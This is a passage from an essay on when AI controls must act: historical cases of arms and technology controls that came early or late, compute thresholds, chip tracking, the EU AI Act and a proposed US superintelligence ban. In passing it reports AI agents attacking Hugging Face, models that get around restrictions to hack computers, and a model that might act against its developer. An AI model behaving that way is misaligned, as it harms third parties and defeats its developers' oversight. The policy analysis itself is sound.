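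Finally, a pause may come too early for researchers to make good use of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He now supports slowing down, because AI is helping to build its successors and because of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

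Amodei's company would have borne some of the cost of a pause in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about research is good. A pause that year would have delayed the more informative models, and researchers would have spent the extra time studying less informative ones. The argument is weaker for institutions, because governments could have used 2023 to hire experts and set up testing without having dangerous models to study. They could also have done this without a pause.

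### Capacity without restriction

Winter and Bullock accept most of the case against early restriction, but they want governments to begin building regulatory capacity now, and to restrict AI only if it becomes clear that they need to. They argue for this on the assumption that AI could bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form these will take, that some government oversight will be necessary, and that building the institutions for it will take years.

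Their list includes company reports to government, whistleblower protection, testing of advanced models, better security for model weights, and hiring many more experts. They would spend almost without limit on this because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. The burden on companies would be small. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting proposal would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

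This is a good answer to the problems of ignorance and delayed benefits. Whether it meets the timing condition depends on what a government can do once it has found a problem. Suppose six months remain before the deadline event, and take these invented figures, in months:

| Preparation | Detect | Decide | Execute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| Capacity only | 1 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
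| Capacity and an existing legal power to act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Reports and tests reduce the time a government needs to detect a problem, and trained staff reduce the time it needs to carry out a response. But if the government needs a new law before it can stop anything, the decision alone may take longer than the time available. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They argue that governments can't wait until the risks are unmistakable to build capacity, because institutions take years to build. The same reasoning applies to passing a restriction, though that could proceed more slowly than they propose to build the staff who would enforce it.

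They do mention one tool that would help, the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. A legislature could pass such a rule today without restricting any current model, and the decision would take days instead of a year. But if the legislature fixes the condition in advance, it may choose badly, as California nearly did with its $100 million threshold. If it leaves the condition to an agency, the agency gets the kind of discretionary power that worries Winter and Bullock, who would rely on elected politicians to oversee it. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

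I would not expect even an if-then rule to work against the fastest events.

Copying or publishing weights can take less than an hour, so the protection has to be in force before anyone detects a problem. Winter and Bullock recognise this for theft and want the US government to publish security standards now, but the standards would be voluntary, with federal grants and contracts as the main incentive. A company that didn't want the government's money could ignore them. A government that has only built capacity could learn that someone was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it would have no legal means of stopping them.

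## Past technologies: controls that came too late, and some that did not

Deadlines of this kind existed long before AI. Several times in the twentieth century, someone proposed a control on a new technology while the control could still work. Governments or scientists adopted some of these controls in time and did not adopt others in time, although a few late controls still worked.

### Before the first hydrogen bomb

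An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and its power has no practical limit. The United States exploded the first one, codenamed Mike, at a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952. It was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Three years earlier, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi had proposed a way to avoid this. In October 1949, a month after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, they suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. Both sat on the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in "The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb" (The New York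 Review of Books, 1982) that their idea amounted to a test ban, which would need no inspectors. A country couldn't be sure that its hydrogen bomb worked until it had exploded one, and other countries could detect the explosion from a distance. This was important because the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and would not let inspectors in.

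Nobody in the government studied the idea. Most of the advisory committee wanted the United States to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did, so Truman saw a choice between building it and giving it up alone. In January 1950, at the seven-minute meeting where he decided, he asked whether the Russians could build one. His advisers nodded, and he told them to go ahead. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he had, and attributes the lack of a third option partly to secrecy. The scientists who understood the subject best had agreed not to discuss it in public, while supporters of the bomb lobbied hard in private.

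Truman's decision didn't end the opportunity, since nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. Bundy put the deadline at the first test. In April 1952 the State Department set up a disarmament panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American scientific research during the war. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested, only as an illustration, a mutual promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. The promise would show whether the Soviet Union kept its word without inspections on its territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a deal without inspection would undercut the American position that inspection had to come first in any disarmament.

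The panel then urged the government to postpone the test, and Bush made the case privately to Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson wouldn't try to stop a programme with so much technical and political momentum. According to Bundy, nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose. Bundy isn't a detached historian on this, because those at the 6 May meeting also agreed to try to recruit him as the panel's executive secretary.

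Bush's idea would have had trouble meeting the timing condition if it depended on an agreement between the two governments. They had only six months, and they later took almost five years to get from the start of test ban talks to a treaty. But Truman could have ordered a postponement alone and used the time to negotiate. The danger was that the Soviet Union would get ahead. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still had plenty of time to match it. Meanwhile it would have had a far larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy found this argument convincing technically but not politically, since a president who had held back and then watched a Soviet success would have suffered badly for it.

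Mike weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. American officials expected to need another 18 months to put one into the stockpile. But the test proved that a large thermonuclear explosion was possible. A month later Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme, passed on reports of an American test to his scientists and told them to make every effort to finish their own device. They tested it in August 1953. Because that device got most of its energy from fission, a ban would have had to say how much fusion made a test thermonuclear. Bundy's essay leaves out this difficulty, and the two governments might have argued about it for a long time.

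Later agreements could still limit nuclear testing. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of earlier dealings between the United States and its rivals, notes that the moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted until 1961. The three countries had already held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, by the National Security Archive's count. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs and continued to develop them through underground tests.

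### A ban that depended on unfinished tests

Governments had more time in the next case, and several officials foresaw the deadline. In the 1960s the United States developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs in order to overwhelm the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Critics worried that because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, each side would gain by firing first in a crisis.

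In *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs explained why a ban on testing these missiles had a deadline. Each superpower could watch the other's test flights from outside its territory, but could not tell how many warheads a missile in a silo carried, which could be one or more than a dozen. Counting them would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. So a ban on flight tests was verifiable, but only until one side had tested enough to trust its missiles. After that, the other side would have to assume that it was deploying them.

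*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces how the American government used the time. State Department officials proposed a general ban on testing new weapons in January 1967. The first MIRV test flight took place on 16 August 1968, and a few days later the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia ended plans for arms talks that autumn. Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and didn't open talks until November. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged him to propose an immediate moratorium on testing. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, advised against it because it would limit Nixon's options. By June the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its main land-based missile and planned 21 more over the following year.

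The ban would have been hard to write. Witnesses told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the Soviet Union might release only one warhead during a test, launch from deep inside its territory, or hide the warheads in a cloud of metal strips to confuse American radar. The subcommittee therefore wanted extra agreements on how each side would conduct its launches. Most sponsors of a moratorium also wanted it to cover an older, less dangerous system, whose warheads all fell on one target, because observers could mistake one kind of test for the other.

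People also disagreed about whether the deadline had already passed. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the subcommittee that the Soviet Union might be able to deploy its three-warhead missile after more work on the ground, without further flight tests. But he also said he knew nobody in the intelligence services who believed the Soviet tests were complete. In October 1969 the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had passed what it called the "point of no return", though it thought very little time remained. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, supports that judgement in an essay for the Stimson Center, the think tank he co-founded, where he writes that the Soviet tests were forerunners of MIRVs rather than tests of actual MIRVs. Foster's warning was wrong, but opponents of a ban could use it.

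At Vienna in 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs that exempted the work it wanted to continue. Krepon quotes the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, on the mismatch. The American proposal would have banned deployment but let the United States keep producing and storing missiles it had already tested. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment, which nobody could verify, but let the Soviet Union keep testing. Smith remarked that a cynic might suspect the two sides of working together to save their MIRVs. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that year, and SALT I, which Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972, did not limit them.

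The American advantage did not last long. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy counted about 5,900 American warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Kieninger writes that the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kissinger told reporters in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), arguing that Kissinger and the other participants knew what would follow and accepted it.

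According to South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, it is nearly impossible to ban MIRVs once a country has fully tested and deployed them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed to cap missile launchers with MIRVs at 1,320 each. In 1991 they signed a treaty that let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried, and by 2014 the United States had reduced all its land-based missiles to one warhead apiece. Although it could put the other warheads back, the deployment proved difficult but possible to reverse. Reversing it took more than forty years and required inspections that the Soviet Union would never have accepted in 1969.

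### Two files

Governments have far less time to control computer files. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that let people encrypt messages on home computers strongly enough to keep governments from reading them. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Friends of Zimmermann's put the program on computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies.

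The threat of a new control had hastened PGP's release. A US Senate bill that year called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read encrypted messages. Zimmermann said the bill was why he released PGP when he did and gave it away. Federal investigators pursued him from 1993 to 1996, then dropped the case without charges. A conviction would not have removed any of the copies already in circulation. Supporters also printed the code in books, which the export rules did not restrict in the same way, and volunteers abroad scanned a later version back into a computer. In January 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

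The export rules still had some effect. For much of the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft put weaker encryption in the web browsers they distributed abroad, because a large company can't ignore a licensing law as easily as an anonymous person with a modem can. The rules failed almost at once to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, but for several years they kept it out of the software that most foreigners used.

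In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make mostly with a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take the files down while officials worked out whether export rules covered them. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The group complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites. Although the department responded within a week, that was too late because a download took only minutes.

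A government could still act against the gun. American law already banned firearms that metal detectors can't find, and Congress renewed the ban that December. Police could also arrest someone who carried or fired one. These laws applied no matter who had the file, but enforcing them required catching someone with the weapon, perhaps after a shooting.

### Two agreements made in time

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were most concerned about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from viruses that might cause cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions.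 The riskier an experiment seemed, the more securely a laboratory had to contain it, and the most dangerous ones remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

The scientists acted after the capability existed but before the methods became routine in thousands of laboratories. Berg's laboratory had joined DNA from different sources in 1972, and other researchers had put foreign genes into bacteria in 1973. The people who could do the work still mostly knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. The pause had a specific purpose and lasted only seven months. It is a good example of how to organise a pause, but weak evidence that pausing prevented a disaster, because the feared experiments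 may have been fairly harmless.

Governments also banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them widely, though several countries had worked on such weapons and a Chinese company had begun to advertise one. In October 1995, at a meeting in Vienna, they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering. The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal since.

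The protocol has no inspection system. A soldier can also damage someone's eyes with a laser meant for measuring distance, so the underlying capability never went away. It probably helped that armies gave up very little, since they could keep their lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs, and that hospitals would see the injuries if an army used blinding weapons in any number. Timing may also have helped, because few companies or officers depended on the weapon yet, but the fact that armies gave up so little seems to explain at least as much.

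### Ships that navies could scrap

The Washington Naval Treaty came very late, but it still worked for over a decade. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922, when they already had large fleets and were building more battleships. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, with equal limits for the United States and Britain and a limit three-fifths as large for Japan. It also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, including some unfinished ones.

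Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval race continued for years after the First World War despite its cost and the good arguments against it. Agreement became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. On this reading, the delay helped, because by 1922 the governments had seen what the race was costing them.

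They could also reverse it. A battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, so a navy could lie about its exact weight but could hardly hide it. After scrapping a ship, a navy still had engineers who knew how to build one, but it needed a yard, steel and several more years to replace it. Scrapping therefore removed a capability in a way that deleting one copy of PGP could not.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies began competing in cruisers instead. Discussing MIRVs in 1969, Smith warned that by leaving some weapons uncontrolled "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and his description also fits the cruisers well. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

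### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the control covered | Could others see compliance? | Who had to agree | When it became too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | A test | Yes, from abroad | Two states; one for a postponement | The first successful test |
| MIRVs, 1967–70 | A series of tests | Mostly, with rules on how to launch | Two states | When one side trusted its missiles |
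| PGP, 1991–2000 | A file | No | One programmer; afterwards, everyone with a copy | The upload |
| Liberator, 2013 | A file | No | One group; afterwards, everyone with a copy | The upload |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The use of knowledge in experiments | Partly, through publications and funders | A small research community | Probably when the methods became routine |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | An object | Hardly, before its use | States able to build one | No clear point; harder after wide deployment |
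| Battleships, 1922 | An object | Yes | Five states | Never, while navies could scrap them |

The ability to check compliance with a ban matters less than one might expect. The United States and the Soviet Union could see each other's missile tests well enough to make a ban practical, but they didn't agree on one. The laser ban has held up well so far, even though governments could barely check compliance.

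The number of people who have to agree is a better guide to timing. Before June 1991, Zimmermann could have kept PGP from the public by himself. A few weeks later, a government that wanted to withdraw it would have needed the cooperation of everyone with a copy, including people it couldn't identify. The hydrogen bomb test had a weaker effect of the same kind. The same number of countries had to agree, but one side would now have to surrender a weapon, whereas before the test both sides had only needed to promise not to start.

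### How far to trust the comparison

Anyone writing about missed deadlines will look for controls that came late and failed. There are plenty, but they don't show how often early controls work. CNA therefore included both failures and successes among its cases, and one of the failures was early. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal two weeks later. The 1946 plan for atomic energy also failed, although it came before the Soviet Union had a bomb. At The Hague in 1899, many governments agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, and all the major armies on the Western Front were soon using gas shells.

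Some late controls have also succeeded. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention came after decades of production and use in several wars, yet by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Stored chemical weapons, like battleships, can be counted and destroyed. Acting early therefore doesn't guarantee that a control will work, and a late control can still do a great deal of good if there is something left to remove.

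The sample has another bias, which is harder to correct. Because the hydrogen bomb turned out to be important, historians write more about it than about weapons that governments feared, didn't control and then found useless. Someone who had demanded a ban on each of those weapons would have been wrong most of the time and done some harm, but those mistakes wouldn't appear in a table like the one above.

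This does little to weaken the conclusion about files, which depends on copying being easy and on nobody being able to find all the copies, not on the number of cases. The claim that the United States missed a chance with the hydrogen bomb is less certain, because it depends on how Stalin would have responded to a proposal he never received. Bundy says that Stalin might have refused and that an agreement might not have lasted. He also found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated before starting their own programme. But the proposal avoided the inspections they most disliked, and neither country yet had such a weapon to give up. In 1964, by contrast, the Soviet Union rejected a freeze on missiles that would have locked in an American lead.

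The offer could have been worth making even if it was unlikely to succeed. If York was right, a delay of some months would have exposed the United States to little military danger, and a refusal would have left the country in about the same position as before. Bundy's case is therefore stronger as a criticism of the government for never examining a low-risk option than as a claim about what would have happened.

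In the MIRV case, lack of time may not have been the real problem. Krepon says in the Arms Control Wonk essay that an official committee of outside advisers told Nixon's administration it could monitor a test ban without inspectors. He thinks the administration wanted freedom of action more than it wanted a ban. Nixon had more than a year before testing finished, and another year would probably not have changed his mind. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks and thought it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have got the Pentagon to accept both a ban and strict limits on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

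That makes MIRVs a poor example of a government that simply ran out of time, although lack of time and lack of will are hard to separate. Acheson refused to help Bush in 1952 because the hydrogen bomb programme already had so much support, much of it gained since 1949. Each successful MIRV test similarly made the weapon more real to the generals who wanted it. A proposal can become politically impossible well before its technical deadline, so the political deadline is the one that matters in those cases.

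### What carries over to AI

PGP and the Liberator are the closest parallels to publishing an AI model's weights. One person or a small group could publish the files in minutes, without anyone's permission. Publication was irreversible, and officials began to respond only afterwards. But unlike PGP, the largest open-weight models can't run on a home computer, which may leave governments some control over who uses them.

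The nuclear test bans are much less useful as a model. They relied on a test that no builder could skip and that other countries could observe. An AI developer tests its model inside its own data centre, where no foreign government can watch. Satellite photographs of the building don't show what the chips are training or how capable the result is. Both superpowers also needed many test flights, because a general won't stake a country's defence on a missile that works half the time. But someone who uses AI to search for software flaws can let it fail a thousand times and use the one attempt that succeeds. An AI capability can therefore be dangerous long before anyone has finished testing it, so a ban meant to stop developers from finishing their tests would have little time to work.

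One difficulty from the MIRV talks does carry over to AI. The moratorium's supporters had to include a less dangerous type of missile because outsiders couldn't reliably tell it from the more dangerous one. A limit on the computation in a training run is imprecise in the same way. Regulators may still prefer it to a rule about dangerous capabilities because they can check it, which is also why the subcommittee preferred a broad test ban.

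Governments can confiscate or destroy advanced chips, as they could battleships, but chips are much harder to track. A fleet had a few dozen battleships, which were too large for a navy to lose track of. A single data centre can have more than 100,000 GPUs, and a smuggler can fit a useful number of them in a van. Counting chips will therefore work better if governments start before many have gone missing.

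The scientists behind the 1974 pause had advantages that AI companies mostly lack. They published their work, many of them relied on the same public funder, and they lost little from a few months' delay except some papers. The leading AI developers are also few, which helps, but they compete for customers and investors and keep many of their methods secret. A company that paused would therefore have more to lose and less assurance that the others had stopped.

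Announcing a control in advance can also prompt people to act before it takes effect. The nuclear powers hurried through tests before the 1958 moratorium, and Zimmermann released PGP because he feared a law that Congress never passed. A developer who hears that a government plans to ban the publication of model weights next year has the same reason to publish now. If a step is quick and irreversible, the government would need to ban it as soon as it announces the ban, or at least freeze it temporarily while legislators work out the details.

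Leicht draws a more pessimistic lesson from history. He thinks meaningful international agreements are nearly impossible before very powerful AI arrives, because the United States sees little to gain from them, governments disagree about how important AI is, and their priorities will change several times during any negotiation. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products and almost failed once national leaders started to care about it. He expects governments to act only after a crisis or when a race becomes too expensive, and gives the Washington treaty as an example of the latter. He advises preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt quickly when that happens.

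This is probably right about how governments behave, and the preparation he recommends would shorten the time they need to decide. But the leaders who met in Washington could wait because the ships were still there to scrap. After an AI crisis, governments could still count chips, close data centres or restrict the next training run. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model that caused the crisis, even a very good proposal, prepared in advance, for keeping it secret would be useless.

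## Controls that must act before training

Once a company has finished training a model, a government can restrict its use or stop the company from training another, but it can't prevent that model from existing. Four controls are mainly useful before then: chip controls, notices or licences for large training runs, exclusion of dangerous data, and limits on publishing training methods. Some still have considerable value after the run ends, but for different reasons.

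### Chips

Chip controls act earliest. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Tracking would go further by recording where each chip goes and who holds it. Taking chips away from a developer that has already finished a training run slows its next run and limits how many copies of the finished model it can operate, but doesn't remove the model.

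A government can tighten export rules again more easily than it can get chips back. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A later ban would not recover any chips delivered before it.

Tracking chips is still worthwhile if it starts late, because the stock of chips grows fast. Barnett and colleagues cited a 2025 forecast that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years. If so, about 90% of the computing power at the end of those two years would come from chips made during them, and a government that began tracking at the start would know where most of it was. But the untracked 10% would equal the world's supply two years earlier, which was enough to train the leading models of that time, and better methods would get more out of it.

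### The case for counting computation

Rules on training runs usually depend on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in the run. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in a real training run it might manage 40% of that. This gives a rough idea of how long a developer would take to reach the threshold:

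| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

The argument for governing AI at this stage has three premises:

1. The computation used in training largely determines what a model can do.
2. Outsiders can detect large training runs.
3. Few organisations can carry them out.

If all three premises are true, a government can find the training runs that matter and deal with a handful of companies before a dangerous capability exists. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened each premise, some more than others.

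### Does computation determine capability?

Training with more computation usually improves a model if the developer keeps its method the same, but the relationship is much less reliable between developers with different methods. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights per token, according to its technical report. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The company then used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into R1 for a reported $294,000, about 5% of the cost of the base model's final run. Neither a rule based only on the EU threshold nor one based on California's $100 million threshold would have covered R1.

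Reinforcement learning is training, so a law can count it toward a model's total training computation. But it can add a lot of capability with very little computation. A regulator that approved a base model because of its size would know little about what the developer could turn it into a few weeks later.

Computing time at the point of use raises a different objection, because no total of training computation includes it. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if the model works much longer on each question. These numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. The saving in training also has a price, since the user pays for the longer answer every time. Suppose the larger model spends 10¹⁶ operations on a hard question and the smaller one 10¹⁸. The two use the same total computation after:

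(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) ÷ (10¹⁸ − 10¹⁶) = 10⁸ questions

A company with millions of customers would soon pass 100 million questions, so it has a good reason to train the larger model and cross the threshold. A criminal group that wants a few thousand software flaws would stay far below that number, so the smaller model would suit it better. On these assumptions, the threshold still covers most big commercial models but misses the one that a small group of attackers would choose to build. The extent to which running a model for longer can make up for less training depends on the task, and for some tasks it may hardly help.

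Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. At the rates of improvement that Barnett cites, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations takes between about 3 × 10²¹ and 10²⁴ two years later. Distillation can lower the figure further. Meanwhile, budgets grow, and ordinary models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover efficient models, but raise it to avoid covering many unimportant ones.

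### Can outsiders find the runs, and are there still few of them?

The chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations are hard to hide, since ten thousand H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts with their servers and cooling. But an inspector who finds the data centre still doesn't know whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts at problems, as it does for customers. It is also easier to spread over many sites, because each site can generate attempts without constant contact with the others. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, training it by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. INTELLECT-2 began from an existing open-weight model and improved on it only modestly, so it is evidence that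 the method works, but not that anyone can reach the frontier with it.

The premise that few organisations can train a model holds best for the most expensive models. Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and all of them depend on a small number of chip factories. But many more can afford to match last year's frontier, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less.

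The three premises therefore describe the first developer to reach a new capability much better than the ones that follow. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful as a "pre-screen", a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but can't be a complete system of regulation. That seems right, and it also means regulators shouldn't treat a model as safe just because it falls below the threshold.

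### Notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses its threshold in roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

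Ansari describes current regimes as imposing obligations when the training run is complete, but those last words can make the notice due much earlier. According to the Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate computing resources in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). A company that has reserved 100,000 H100s for a month knows before the first day that it will pass 10²⁵ operations. If it found out only on crossing that threshold, it could do nearly five times as much training again before the two-week deadline.

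A provider that gives notice doesn't need the European Commission's permission for the training run, and nothing in the procedure allows the Commission to forbid it. According to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can designate models itself. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

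The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, but it has not postponed these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company that has already trained its model can lose European customers as a result, but it still has the model.

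The Commission also depends heavily on companies for information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. An unreported training run would be harder to notice than an attack, because it has no victim to report it.

### A permit in the United States

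Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the bill's summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

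According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would submit a plan to the department before development and would need its final approval before public deployment. Only the first review controls training, because a refusal at that stage would prevent the model from being built.

The bill addresses some weaknesses of a fixed threshold. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department could adjust the threshold as the technology changed, and that companies would have to give the department access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, proposes a "corporate death penalty"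 for companies.

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it as one of six such traits. This rule doesn't depend on a system's size or on counting operations, so it could catch an efficient model like R1.

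The ban may have come too late. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release says today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. If current models already have the banned traits, the ban can no longer prevent that level of capability. It would instead require withdrawing or deleting models that people use every day, which is far harder and, for models that anyone can download, impossible to complete. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but any exemption for existing models would have to be written into the bill.

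According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. But the department could never be sure that every copy was gone.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Wilkins found it gaining support among Democrats, who were about to take control. They would need to reintroduce it in January because bills expire with each Congress. Trump also opposes this kind of regulation. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" on AI that improves itself, which might attract some Republicans.

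### Permission before anyone knows

When training requires a licence, the regulator must decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, which is a large drawback that careful drafting can't remove.

Developers can train small models first and extrapolate to larger ones. This predicts quite well how accurately a larger model will guess the next token, but much less well whether it will be able to break into a bank's computer systems. Learning about such capabilities is mostly what Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning, because the training run itself produces the information the regulator wants.

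Suppose a regulator receives 50 applications for training runs in a year, and two of the runs would produce a model too dangerous for anyone to hold. If the regulator can't tell which two, it can prevent both only by refusing all 50, which also blocks 48 useful models. These numbers are invented, and the real proportion could be much higher or lower, but a threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't separate the two from the 48. This is a strong reason to use the threshold to decide which companies must submit plans and protect their weights, and to require much better evidence before refusing a run.

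A refusal also has to be better than letting the company train the model and then deciding whether to release it. That alternative keeps most of the benefit and gives the regulator a finished model to test. It fails if the model is dangerous even in its developer's hands, because a thief might copy it, staff might use it to build something worse, or it might act against its developer. The case for requiring a training licence rather than just a release permit therefore depends on how far one trusts data-centre security and internal supervision to prevent these harms. Much of the disagreement between Sanders and his critics is probably about this, although the public argument is mostly about whether superintelligence is near.

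Regulators can reduce the problem by approving part of a training run and reviewing the results before approving more, which requires planned stops.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

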